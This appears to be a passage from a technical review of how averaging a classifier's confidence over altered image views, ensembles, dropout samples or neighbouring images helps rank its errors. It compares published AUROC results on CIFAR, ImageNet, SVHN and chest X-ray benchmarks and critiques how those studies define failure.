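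In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) study a family of averages that contains both rules. They measure performance by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. They prove that for both rules, and everything between them in the family, the combined log-likelihood is at least the average of the separate ones on every input. They construct counterexamples outside that range. As with Kimura's theorem, the result guarantees that the combination does at least as well as its members do on average, but not as well as any particular member, such as the original view.

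In their experiments with groups of ten separately trained networks, the best setting lay between the two rules for skin images and film reviews. For CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in a hundred classes, it lay slightly beyond the mean of probabilities, on the side away from logit averaging.

Overconfidence may be one reason to prefer averaging logits. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) works through a case in which two models use independent evidence. Each model's evidence justifies odds of 4 to 1, but each model outputs 16 to 1, which doubles the log-odds. The correct combined odds are 4 times 4, or 16 to 1, and averaging the two models' log-odds gives the same result. The argument doesn't carry over directly to altered copies of one photograph, because they aren't independent evidence.

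*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) reports that averaging logits was more accurate than averaging probabilities in groups of two to eight networks that process different kinds of input. Calibrating the networks before averaging their probabilities reduced the difference, which is consistent with overconfidence being one of its causes.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares averaging probabilities with averaging log-odds for repeated forecasts by an AI system, where a failed run counts as a forecast of 0.5. If four runs give 0.95 and one fails, averaging probabilities lowers the forecast from 0.95 by about 9 percentage points, while averaging log-odds lowers it by only about 4. Averaging log-odds did not consistently do better, and the paper notes that the convexity argument for squared error applies only to the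 mean of probabilities.

These comparisons measured accuracy, likelihood or forecast error, and none shows which rule ranks a fixed set of answers better. The better rule may depend largely on how an alteration goes wrong. If it leaves the model undecided, at around 0.5, logit averaging loses less information. If it makes the model confidently switch to another class, the mean of probabilities is safer, because one bad alteration in ten can lower it by at most 0.1, while an average of logits has no such limit.

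## Image experiments that keep the predictions fixed

Theory doesn't determine how much noise the views of an image share, or how much the alterations shrink the confidence gap between right and wrong answers, so both have to be measured on real networks. Bahat and Shakhnarovich report the most direct test in the 2020 paper where they derive the averaged score. They kept the answers of trained classifiers fixed and ranked them once by raw confidence and once by averaged confidence.

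### How the test worked

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, SVHN and STL-10. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers, in images 32 pixels wide. STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes, 96 pixels wide.

The method needed no training, but it did need some labelled images to choose the alterations. For each dataset they set aside a labelled part, between 2% and 10% of the images, and used it to search for a set of alterations that ranked errors well. They chose 13 alterations for CIFAR-10, 17 for SVHN, 24 for ImageNet and 40 for CIFAR-100. For STL-10 they used 35 with one type of network and 13 with another. Most of the alterations are shifts, often combined with mirroring. The ImageNet set also has small rotations, a 10% zoom and changes in brightness. They then compared the two scores on the remaining images, 49,000 of them for ImageNet.

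Bahat and Shakhnarovich score each ranking with their own measure, the area over the risk-coverage curve (AORC), which is 0 for the worst possible order and 1 for a perfect one. Their appendix also gives AUROCs, which match the AORC values to the last printed digit.

One would expect this if their curve plots accepted errors as a share of all images rather than of accepted images. Swapping a right answer with an adjacent wrong one would then change the area by the same amount anywhere in the list, so the area would depend only on how many pairs are in the wrong order. Their other figures also fit this reading, so the numbers below can be read as ordinary AUROCs.

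### The gains

| Dataset and network | Accuracy | AUROC, raw confidence | AUROC, averaged confidence | Accuracy if the average picks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-8 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-8 | 0.744 | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.758 |
| SVHN, VGG-8 | 0.896 | 0.690 | 0.839 | 0.766 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.565 | 0.849 | 0.863 | 0.579 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.697 | 0.858 | 0.869 | 0.708 |
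| ImageNet, ResNeXt | 0.793 | 0.862 | 0.873 | 0.798 |
| STL-10, ELU network | 0.684 | 0.779 | 0.813 | 0.703 |
| STL-10, Wide-ResNet trained with mirroring | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| STL-10, Wide-ResNet trained without mirroring | 0.878 | 0.913 | 0.931 | 0.890 |

Averaged confidence ranked errors better in all nine comparisons. Seven of the gains were between 0.011 and 0.018. The other two were 0.034 for the ELU network and 0.149 for SVHN. The three ImageNet networks differ a lot in accuracy but gained about the same amount.

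Averaging also raised the AUROC on a more lenient ImageNet task, in which an answer counts as right if the correct class is among the network's top five. The confidence in this task is the sum of those five classes' probabilities. The AUROC rose by 0.006 for AlexNet and ResNet-18 and by 0.010 for ResNeXt.

Even a gain of 0.01 in AUROC can make a noticeable difference to someone who checks the least confident answers. The area under the precision-recall curve measures the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over cut-offs. For the Wide-ResNet trained with mirroring, this area rose from 0.536 to 0.622, while the AUROC rose by 0.013. For ResNeXt on ImageNet, the area rose from 0.612 to 0.648.

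Bahat and Shakhnarovich give no confidence intervals. For an AUROC of 0.862 on 49,000 images with a fifth of the answers wrong, a standard formula gives a typical sampling error of about 0.002, so the ImageNet gain of 0.011 is very unlikely to be chance. CIFAR-10 has only about 600 wrong answers, which makes the sampling error about 0.007, more than half of the gain on that dataset. The uncertainty in the gain is smaller than this because both scores rank the same images and much of the sampling error cancels, but the CIFAR-10 result still wouldn't be convincing by itself.

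They didn't measure calibration, so the experiment has no bearing on whether averaged confidence is closer to the true chance of being right.

### What the gain on house numbers means in practice

Bahat and Shakhnarovich also report the gain in coverage for SVHN. A user who tolerates a risk of 1% can accept 17% of the answers with raw confidence and 56% with averaged confidence, or 9,013 more of the 22,778 images. On ImageNet with ResNeXt, the same comparison shows a gain of only 1.7 percentage points, or 818 more images out of 49,000.

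The 1% risk is probably a share of all images, although the paper defines risk as the error rate among accepted answers. At 56% coverage, the paper equates a drop in risk of 2.49 percentage points with 567 images. That is 2.49% of all 22,778 images, whereas 2.49% of the accepted ones would be about 318. If so, the user accepts about 228 wrong answers with either score, which would be 5.9% of the accepted answers under raw confidence and 1.8% under averaged confidence. Averaging is still a big improvement, since the user accepts 9,013 more answers with no more errors, but the accepted answers would be less than 99% accurate.

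### The bootstrap variant

Bahat and Shakhnarovich also tested a bootstrap variant. They drew a new set of the same size at random from an image's views, so that some views appeared more than once and others not at all. They then computed the averaged confidence on this new set, and repeated the process 1,000 times for each image.

The scores of all images then go into one list, sorted from highest to lowest. The image with the most entries among the first 1,000 gets the top rank. All of its entries are then deleted, and the image with the most entries among the first 1,000 that remain gets the next rank. This repeats until every image has a rank.

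An image's resampled scores center on its plain averaged confidence, so this procedure can order two images differently from the plain average only because of how widely their scores spread. In effect, the variant combines averaged confidence with some disagreement between views.

It ranked errors a little better than the plain average on every dataset except SVHN. The largest improvements were on CIFAR-100, from 0.881 to 0.889, and for the ELU network, from 0.813 to 0.819. On CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and for the two Wide-ResNets, the difference was below 0.002, which hardly justifies the added complexity.

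On SVHN the AUROC dropped from 0.839 to 0.812. Bahat and Shakhnarovich don't explain this. The SVHN alterations may be so strong that right answers become unstable too, which would make spread a poor sign of error. Bahat and Shakhnarovich do point out that the bootstrap assumes independent samples, which altered copies of one image are not.

### Is one altered view enough?

Averaging might help because it cancels noise, or because the model's confidence on altered views separates right answers from wrong ones better than its confidence on the original does. In the second case, confidence on a single altered view should also work better than confidence on the original.

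Bahat and Shakhnarovich tried this on the small labelled subsets. They ranked the answers by the highest probability on just one altered view, which gave these AUROCs:

| View used for the score | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | STL-10, trained with mirroring | STL-10, trained without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.681 | 0.887 | 0.899 |
| Mirrored | 0.853 | 0.386 | 0.890 | 0.868 |
| Shifted down 5 pixels | 0.821 | 0.680 | 0.887 | 0.908 |
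| Shifted up 5 pixels | 0.810 | 0.674 | 0.896 | 0.904 |
| Mirrored and shifted up 5 pixels | 0.818 | 0.407 | 0.898 | 0.874 |
| Rotated 3 degrees | 0.804 | 0.666 | 0.817 | 0.832 |
| Flipped top to bottom | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.563 | 0.608 |
| Red and blue swapped | 0.634 | 0.673 | 0.779 | 0.822 |

On CIFAR-100, each of the seven altered views in the table ranks errors worse than the original, yet the average over 40 alterations beats the original by 0.014 on the main test images. This suggests that this gain comes from combining views, as the noise model predicts, and not from any view that is better by itself. The evidence is incomplete because most of the 40 alterations, including many smaller shifts, aren't in the table. But the ranking generally got worse as the shift grew, so there is no sign that some other shift would do much better than no shift.

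The STL-10 columns are less clear. Several shifted views beat the original by up to 0.011, but the subsets are small, and differences of that size could easily be chance.

The table also shows which alterations suit which images. Mirroring barely hurts the ranking on CIFAR-100, but makes it worse than random on house numbers. Swapping red and blue badly hurts the ranking on photographs but has almost no effect on house numbers, whose color doesn't matter.

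### Alterations the network saw in training

Networks often train on altered copies of their training images so that they learn to ignore the alterations. If this works, the network gives nearly the same output on an image and its mirror image, and averaging the two should add little. In the noise model, this training raises the correlation between the views.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich tested this with the two Wide-ResNets, one of which was trained on mirrored images. Using only the original and its mirror image as views raised the AUROC by 0.0025 for that network and by 0.0139 for the other. Using the full set of alterations raised it by 0.013 and 0.018, respectively, a smaller difference.

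For the network trained without mirroring, the mirrored view alone ranked errors clearly worse than the original on the small subset, at 0.868 against 0.899. Averaging the two still ranked errors better than the original alone on the main test images. A weaker view can therefore be worth including if its mistakes are different enough from those of the stronger one.

This experiment compares only two networks, which also differ slightly in accuracy. The result fits the theory well, but we would need several training runs of each kind to know how big the effect usually is.

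### Why house numbers behave differently

On SVHN, averaging improved the ranking of errors more than on any other dataset, but using the average to choose answers cut accuracy from 0.896 to 0.766. Choosing answers this way raised accuracy on all the other datasets.

The alterations are probably the reason. Of the sixteen shifts that Bahat and Shakhnarovich list for SVHN, ten move the image by at least 8 pixels, a quarter of its width, and the largest move it by 14 pixels both sideways and up. A shift that large can cut off part of the digit being classified or, since house numbers often have more than one digit, bring its neighbor towards the middle.

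Suppose the network classifies a 3 correctly with a confidence of 0.97 and misclassifies a 5 as a 6 with a confidence of 0.98. Averaged over all the shifted views, its confidence is 0.40 for "3" and 0.50 for a neighboring 7 in the first image, and 0.15 for "6" in the second. Raw confidence ranks the error above the correct prediction, while averaged confidence ranks the correct prediction higher. But choosing the class with the highest average would change the correct 3 to a 7.

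So an alteration can be bad for the answers and still good for ranking them. Bahat and Shakhnarovich had also selected the alterations for how well they ranked errors, and that selection had no reason to avoid shifts that damage the answers. (SVHN isn't the only case of damage: *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) finds that averaging can hurt the classification of medical images.)

Even on the new, worse answers, averaged confidence ranked errors better than raw confidence, with an AUROC of 0.770 against 0.702. The earlier 0.839 and 0.690 aren't comparable because they were measured on different answers. On CIFAR-100, taking the answers from the average raised accuracy but lowered the AUROC of averaged confidence from 0.881 to 0.868, perhaps only because this fixed some easily spotted errors.

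The SVHN gain may not be typical. Raw confidence had an AUROC of only 0.690 on this network, against 0.779 or more everywhere else, which left more room for improvement. The result also comes from a single network, with shifts picked for this dataset. The gains of 0.01 to 0.02 on photographs are a better guide to what a user could expect.

### Averaging over views of an ensemble

Averaging over views might add nothing to a deep ensemble, which already averages over several networks. To test this, Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained four more Wide-ResNets on STL-10 from different random starting points and averaged the outputs of all five networks.

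The ensemble had an accuracy of 0.907 and an AUROC of 0.922 on the original images. Averaging its confidence over the altered views as well, while keeping its answers fixed, raised the AUROC to 0.932. This gain of 0.009 is somewhat smaller than the 0.013 gain from the same views for one of its networks. Averaging over networks and averaging over views therefore seem to remove partly different noise.

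Each of the five networks has to process every view, so 35 alterations require at least 175 runs per image.

### The earlier version with a trained detector

The plain average simplified an older method. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, also kept the classifier's answers fixed, but trained a second, small network to predict which answers were wrong.

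Each image had five altered copies: one mirrored, one blurred sideways, one converted to gray, one with more contrast, and one with a change in brightness. The classes were ranked by the classifier's scores on the original, and the detector received the scores of the top classes (20 for ImageNet), in that order, for the original and all five copies. The detector learned from labelled images that the classifier hadn't trained on.

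Bahat and Shakhnarovich report that this detector found errors better than earlier methods on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But the detector could learn to use the average, the disagreement between views, the gap between the top two classes, or any mixture of these, so the result isn't evidence for averaging itself. The 2020 experiments are more informative because they change only whether the score comes from the original image or is averaged over views.

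### Tests on newer models

The newest network design in the 2020 experiments dates from 2016. No one seems to have repeated the test on vision models from 2025 or 2026 while keeping the predictions fixed and ranking ordinary errors, though two papers from 2026 come close.

Kalita and Singh marked answers right or wrong on the original images. On their fourteen CIFAR-10 networks, mean confidence raised AUROC by 0.019, slightly more than in the 2020 experiment on the same dataset. This went against the prediction they had made before running part of their experiments, that no score based on altered views would beat raw confidence at finding errors on clean images.

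It is only a partial replication. The paper doesn't specify whether it averages the confidence in the original answer or the confidence in whichever class is highest on each view. The fourteen networks are mostly older designs, such as VGG and ResNet. Mean confidence only tied with raw confidence on the other set of thirteen models, which were pretrained on ImageNet and given just a new final layer for CIFAR-10. Three of these were vision transformers, a newer type of network. The paper doesn't explain the tie or give an interval for either comparison, so it's unclear whether the way the models were trained caused the tie.

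Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 models, including recent ones trained on images paired with text. Like Bahat and Shakhnarovich, they average the probability of one fixed class, but they rank images that a model classifies correctly, to predict which ones it will get wrong after someone displays them on a screen or prints them, and photographs them again.

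They made 18 views of each image by mirroring, shifting, zooming, rotating and brightening it. Under mild photographic conditions, averaging over these views raised the AUROC only from 0.778 to 0.791 for screens and from 0.678 to 0.688 for prints. The number of views mattered in the way one would expect from highly correlated noise:

| Altered views averaged | AUROC, screens | AUROC, prints |
|---|---|---|
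| None (raw confidence) | 0.778 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 0.777 | 0.679 |
| 3 | 0.787 | 0.685 |
| 6 | 0.789 | 0.686 |
| 18 | 0.791 | 0.688 |

On average, a single altered view did no better than the original, and nearly all the gain came from the first six views. This is similar to the CIFAR-100 result, but on many more models and with a different kind of failure.

Wei and colleagues also tested how much tuning the alterations helps. They used labelled failures to pick 18 of 30 candidates, then measured how many failures were among the 20% of images ranked most at risk. Compared with the untuned set, this share rose by 0.4 percentage points for screens and 0.1 for prints. Tuning is therefore less likely to have produced most of the 2020 gains on photographs, though it may well have mattered for house numbers.

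Views with blur, noise, fog and other damage gave much larger gains. Averaging over 18 of these gave AUROCs of 0.854 for screens and 0.801 for prints. Resampling groups of related models put the advantage over the milder alterations at 0.058 to 0.067 for screens and 0.100 to 0.123 for prints. Noise reduction from averaging can't fully explain the gains, because even one damaged view beat the original on average, with AUROCs of 0.799 for screens and 0.730 for prints.

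Damaged views may do well because they resemble what the score has to predict. A photograph of a screen or a print is a degraded copy of the image, so a model that does poorly on blurred images is likely to do poorly on the photograph too. Wei and colleagues excluded ordinary errors, which the model already makes on the clean image, from their ranking, so their result gives no reason to expect blur and noise to detect those errors better than mild shifts do.

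## Comparisons with ensembles, dropout and disagreement scores

Besides altering the input, one can get several predictions for an image by training several networks, running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, or looking up the network's predictions for similar images. With any of these methods, one can rank answers by the mean of the predictions, as averaged confidence does, or by how much the predictions differ.

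### Four sources of predictions

| Source | What varies | What stays the same | Cost of $m$ predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | the view | the network | $m$ runs |
| Deep ensemble | the network | the image | $m$ training runs and $m$ runs |
| Dropout samples | which neurons are active | the image and the trained weights | $m$ runs |
| Neighbouring test items | the image | the network | a search for similar images |

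Dropout switches off a random share of a network's neurons at each training step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Normally all neurons are active after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off, so repeated runs on the same image give different outputs.

A deep ensemble resembles the panel of radiologists in the chest film experiment, while the other three methods are more like one radiologist rereading a film. Neighbours are a special case, because a photograph of another dog has different light and a different pose, so it shares less of the noise that every altered copy inherits from the original. But the most similar photograph may show a wolf, which has a different correct answer.

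### What a method is worth in networks

Ashukha and colleagues compared deep ensembles with dropout and six other ways of getting many predictions from one or a few training runs. They scored each method by its deep ensemble equivalent, the smallest number of independently trained networks whose averaged predictions perform at least as well.

They measure performance by the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct class after fitting a temperature. They fit the temperature on half of the test images, measure the log-likelihood on the other half, swap the halves, and repeat this for five random splits. For example, if 50 dropout samples score −0.80, two networks score −0.82 and three score −0.78, then by interpolation the 50 samples perform as well as 2.5 networks.

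On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, many of the methods needed dozens of samples to match a deep ensemble of a few networks. Dropout was in the weakest group, along with other methods that add random variation to a single trained network. Snapshot ensembles, which save copies of a network at several points in a long training run, came closest to deep ensembles. Ashukha and colleagues think separate training runs reach different solutions, while samples taken around one solution are highly correlated. If so, dropout would have a high $\rho$ in the noise formula.

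They then added altered views without adding runs. Normally, all ten networks in an ensemble process the same central crop of the image. In their version, each network processes its own randomly cropped and sometimes mirrored copy. This improved every method on ImageNet. The strongest ensembles gained less on the CIFAR datasets, probably because such tiny images leave little room for different crops.

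On ImageNet, one network averaged over random views did about as well as a plain deep ensemble of the same size. Dropout combined with views was no better than a single network with views. So for someone with one network and enough compute for ten runs, altering the image looks like a better use of those runs than sampling dropout.

That advice concerns the overall quality of the predictions, though. The calibrated log-likelihood correlated with accuracy at more than 0.95, so a method can match an ensemble of many networks mainly because it corrects answers. Ashukha and colleagues don't use AUROC to compare the methods, because each method makes different errors.

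One could compare the methods on ranking alone by taking a single network's answers and scoring each by its average probability over ten networks, ten views or ten dropout samples. In the closest published test, Bahat and Shakhnarovich found that views still helped to rank an ensemble's fixed answers, but they didn't compare averaging over networks with averaging over views with equal compute.

### Lower confidence and calibration

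On ImageNet, random views raised the accuracy of deep ensembles but lowered their log-likelihood. After Ashukha and colleagues refitted the temperature, the ensembles with views also had a higher log-likelihood than those without.

An invented two-class example shows how this can happen. An ensemble is right 90% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.9, so its log-likelihood is −0.325. Random crops raise its accuracy to 92%, but some crops miss most of the object, so the average confidence in every answer drops to 0.7 and the log-likelihood falls to −0.424. Applying a temperature of about 0.35 then raises every confidence to 0.92 and the log-likelihood to −0.279, the best of the three.

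Ashukha and colleagues trace the problem to the extreme crops that are standard for ImageNet. Milder crops fixed it, and in many of their other experiments the views improved calibration. But if someone will refit the temperature anyway, more severe crops can give better results.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* that altering the training data can have a similar effect. They used Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so the network might learn from an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog. Mixup usually improves the calibration of a single network, and so does averaging several networks.

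Adding Mixup to deep ensembles, dropout and a kind of ensemble that needs less compute made them all more accurate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but increased their calibration error. Mixup's blended labels had already made each network underconfident, and averaging lowered the confidence further. Label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct label to the others during training, caused the same problem.

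Wen and colleagues corrected this by applying Mixup only to classes on which the network was overconfident. On ImageNet, with the kind of ensemble that needs less computation, ordinary Mixup raised the calibration error from 2.0% to 2.1%, while the corrected version lowered it to 1.5%. Accuracy was 77.0% without Mixup, 77.5% with ordinary Mixup and 77.4% with the corrected version.

Averaging over views therefore tends to improve calibration for an overconfident network and worsen it for an underconfident one. We can't infer from either result whether the ranking of errors improves. In the two-class example, all answers have equal confidence at each stage (before the crops, after them and after the new temperature), so the AUROC is always 0.5.

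### Averaging over similar test items

Software testers often have many unlabelled images but can label only some, so they want to start with the ones the model probably got wrong. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, found that raw confidence picked out these images as well as DeepGini, a popular score computed from the probabilities of all classes.

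Bao, Sha and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, improve such scores by nearest-neighbour smoothing. For each test image they find the ten most similar images in the test set. They average the network's class probabilities over these ten, and then average the result with the probabilities for the image itself:

$$\tilde p(k \mid x) = \frac{1}{2}\, p(k \mid x) + \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} p(k \mid x_j)$$

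where $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ are the neighbours. Similarity is the cosine similarity between two images' representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes for them internally.

In one example, the network labels a horse as a bird with 99% probability, while its five nearest neighbours are all horses that the network labels correctly with at least 99%. In another, the network labels an airplane correctly with only 32% probability, while five neighbouring airplanes get between 96% and 99%. Smoothing over these neighbours would lower the confidence in the bird label to about 50% and raise the confidence in the airplane label to about 65%, so the correct answer would rank above the wrong one.

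The smoothed score is the highest class probability after smoothing, and that class may differ from the network's original answer. In the horse example, "horse" also ends up at about 0.50. The smoothed score and raw confidence are still compared on how well they find errors in the same predictions, the network's original ones.

Bao and colleagues report the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when the errors come earlier in the list. For a ranking of the whole test set with error rate $e$, it depends only on $e$ and the AUROC:

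$$\text{APFD} = 1 - \frac{e}{2} - (1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

A perfect ranking scores $1 - e/2$. The paper gives this best possible value for each network, so one can work out the error rate and then the AUROC. Converted in this way and averaged over three networks per dataset, the results are:

| Dataset | Raw confidence | Smoothed, the network's own representations | Smoothed, separate representations |
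|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.950 | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.790 | 0.811 | 0.880 |
| SVHN | 0.903 | 0.953 | 0.920 |
| STL-10 | 0.746 | 0.750 | 0.863 |

(MNIST contains handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST small pictures of clothes.)

The gains on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 from separate representations are far larger than the 0.01 to 0.02 that altered views usually gave on photographs. This may be partly because these networks were weak. The CIFAR-10 networks learned from only 20,000 images and misclassified about a third of the test set.

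The separate representations also bring in new information. For the three photographic datasets, they come from a second network that learned from images without labels. If that network groups images of the same class better than the classifier does, smoothing uses it to correct the classifier. The middle column is a fairer comparison with altered views because it uses only the classifier. Its gains range from 0.004 to about 0.05.

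On corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, smoothing raised the APFD by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the network's own representations and 0.5 with separate ones. On images subtly altered to fool the network, smoothing raised the APFD by 3.3 points with the network's own representations but lowered it by 0.45 with separate ones.

Smoothing could also penalize a correct answer about an unusual image if most similar images belong to another class. It needs a large batch of test images, so it can't score a single photograph on its own.

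*MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) compared smoothing with nine other methods for finding the errors of 68 fine-tuned networks, meaning networks adapted from one kind of data to another. The paper's own trained error detector beat all ten. The runner-up changed with the network and with the number of images that testers could label, so smoothing isn't consistently the best of the simpler methods.

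### Mean or spread: dropout samples

The mean of a set of predictions limits their spread. If an answer's average probability over the views is $r$, the variance can't exceed $r(1-r)$, so an answer with an average of 0.99 can't have much spread. At an average of 0.5, the predictions could all be 0.5, or half could be 0 and half 1. A disagreement score distinguishes these two cases, but unlike the mean, it doesn't measure how high the confidence is.

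*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* allows a direct comparison of averaged confidence with a disagreement score, though it uses dropout samples instead of altered views. Its benchmark, FD-Shifts, scores answers by the highest average probability over 50 dropout samples and by the samples' mutual information. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is zero when all samples give the same probabilities, however uncertain the prediction is.

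The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000, for convolutional networks tested on images like their training images. Lower values are better.

| Dataset | Raw confidence | Mean over dropout samples | Disagreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| BREEDS (ImageNet photographs) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 |
| CAMELYON-17 (tissue samples) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 |
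| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 |

The mean beats disagreement on all six datasets. The margin is largest on CIFAR-100, where disagreement is clearly worse than raw confidence. With a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network, the two dropout scores are nearly tied on every dataset, with 0.86 and 0.87 on CIFAR-10.

The comparison with raw confidence is less clear, because dropout sampling can change the answers as well as the scores, and fewer errors would also lower these numbers. Dropout sampling also sometimes did worse than raw confidence. For the transformer on wildlife photographs, the mean over dropout samples scored 113 against 86.1 for raw confidence. On tissue samples unlike the training data, it scored 304 against 62.5.

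### A chest X-ray benchmark with a different kind of failure

Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialUQ*, propose a disagreement score that compares an image with its parts. They cut an X-ray into four quarters and a central crop, enlarge each to full size, and average the network's predictions over the five crops. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between this average $q$ and the prediction $p$ for the whole image:

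$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, h) + \frac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, h), \qquad h = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one distribution is from another. The score is zero if the crops' average prediction matches the prediction for the whole image.

They tested it on 25,596 chest X-rays with a network that gives a separate probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a hernia. These are some of the AUROCs:

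| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five networks, entropy | 0.813 |
| Divergence between crops and whole image | 0.784 |
| Same divergence, with changes in brightness, contrast and noise | 0.755 |
| Dropout, 30 samples | 0.664 |
| Variance across the five networks | 0.658 |
| Variance across the five crops | 0.610 |
| Variance across ten altered copies | 0.584 |
| Raw confidence | 0.401 |
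| Entropy of the single network's prediction | 0.177 |

The same five crops give 0.784 or 0.610, depending on how one summarizes them. Suppose the network assigns pneumonia a probability of 0.9 on the whole image and 0.4 on every crop. The variance across the crops is then zero, but the divergence from the whole-image prediction is large.

Averaged confidence would register this difference too. If $p$ is the raw confidence in an answer and $q$ its average probability on the altered views, then with $m$ views in all

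$$r = p - \frac{m-1}{m}(p - q)$$

Averaged confidence is thus the raw confidence minus most of the drop from the original to the altered views. In the pneumonia example it is 0.48. Unlike the divergence, it still reflects the raw confidence, and it rises if the altered views raise the probability. Mahbub and colleagues didn't include it among their scores, although they had the predictions needed to compute it.

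Their results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. For each X-ray they compute the Brier score, the average squared difference between the 14 probabilities and the truth (1 if the finding is present and 0 if it isn't). They count the quarter of the images with the worst scores as failures. So a quarter of the predictions fail however good the network is, and failure depends on the probabilities themselves rather than on whether an answer is right.

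This explains how raw confidence can have an AUROC below 0.5, which means that failures tend to have higher confidence than successes. The network's training gave rare diseases a very large weight, which seems to have made it predict them far too often. Its average Brier score was about 0.52, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every finding on every X-ray a probability of 0.5.

In an invented example, two patients are healthy. For the first, the network gives 0.5 to all 14 findings, which is as unsure as it can be. The Brier score is 0.25, far below the failure cut-off of 0.56. For the second, the network gives 0.9 to ten findings and 0 to the other four. It looks much more confident, but the Brier score is 0.58, which counts as a failure.

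A score that reliably ranks errors backwards is still useful because it can be reversed. Reversing entropy raises its AUROC from 0.177 to 0.823. Anyone with enough labels to notice the direction could therefore rank these failures better with reversed entropy than with the divergence, using one run instead of six. With a second network, EfficientNet-B4, reversed entropy would reach 0.879, against 0.784 for the divergence. Mahbub and colleagues also trained a combination of four scores, including entropy, on labelled images. It reached 0.832 on the first network, only slightly more than reversed entropy alone.

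The value of 0.401 isn't stable either. Four more training runs of the same network gave raw confidence AUROCs between 0.574 and 0.582, while the divergence stayed between 0.783 and 0.790. The ensemble's 0.813 also comes from entropy, and it's hard to see why averaging five such networks would turn high entropy from a sign of success into a sign of failure.

The picture is very different on ImageNet, where Mahbub and colleagues tested three networks:

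| Network | Raw confidence | Divergence | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.913 | 0.717 | 0.917 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.923 | 0.710 | 0.937 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.913 | 0.641 | 0.936 |

Raw confidence ranks errors much better than the divergence does here. The combination does slightly better than raw confidence, so the other scores add some information, but it was trained on labelled images and also uses two other scores.

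The paper describes the ImageNet failures both as wrong answers and as the worst quarter by Brier score. If it used the Brier score, the task favors raw confidence, because a correct answer given a probability of only 0.3 could count as a failure.

The chest X-ray results are therefore weak evidence that disagreement beats confidence at finding wrong answers. They do show that variance across views can be a poor summary of those views.

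### Disagreement about pixels

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, reports a much better result for variance across views. The task is to decide whether each pixel of a retinal photograph belongs to a blood vessel. The variance of a pixel's probability over six views (the original, two mirror images and three rotations) had an AUROC of 0.881 for finding misclassified pixels. The AUROC was 0.833 for disagreement scores from an ensemble of five networks and 0.722 for those from 30 dropout samples.

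Maganti's explanation is that most errors occur at vessel edges and in very thin vessels, where the network's output changes when the image is rotated. Perturbing the input may work better for this task than for classifying whole photographs, since a small change at an edge can change a pixel's predicted class but rarely changes a photograph's from dog to cat.

The test set has only 20 photographs, and the dropout figure varies a lot. Another table in the same paper gives 0.838 for 30 dropout samples, which would put dropout level with the ensemble. Each method also makes its own predictions, so the AUROCs aren't computed on exactly the same errors.

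Maganti's comparison leaves out raw confidence. A single network's pixels could be ranked by how far the probability is from 0.5, but Maganti lists the network with an AUROC of 0.5, as if it offered no way to rank them. The comparison also doesn't score pixels by the mean over views, so we can't tell whether the variance does better than the mean.

One result suggests that disagreement alone misses some information about errors. Maganti multiplied the disagreement score by a factor that is 1 when the predicted probability is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1. Setting aside the 10% of pixels with the highest dropout disagreement cut the error rate among the rest by 14.7%. With the factor, the cut was 38.6%. The factor made little difference for altered views, where it lowered the share of pixels set aside for a 55.1% cut from 13.2% to 12.1%.

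### How hard raw confidence is to beat

People are often sceptical of new confidence scores because of the FD-Shifts benchmark. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* concludes that none of the published methods it tested beat simple softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures. Three of these methods trained a special confidence output, and they performed poorly even on the datasets they were designed for. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* reached a similar conclusion for medical images.

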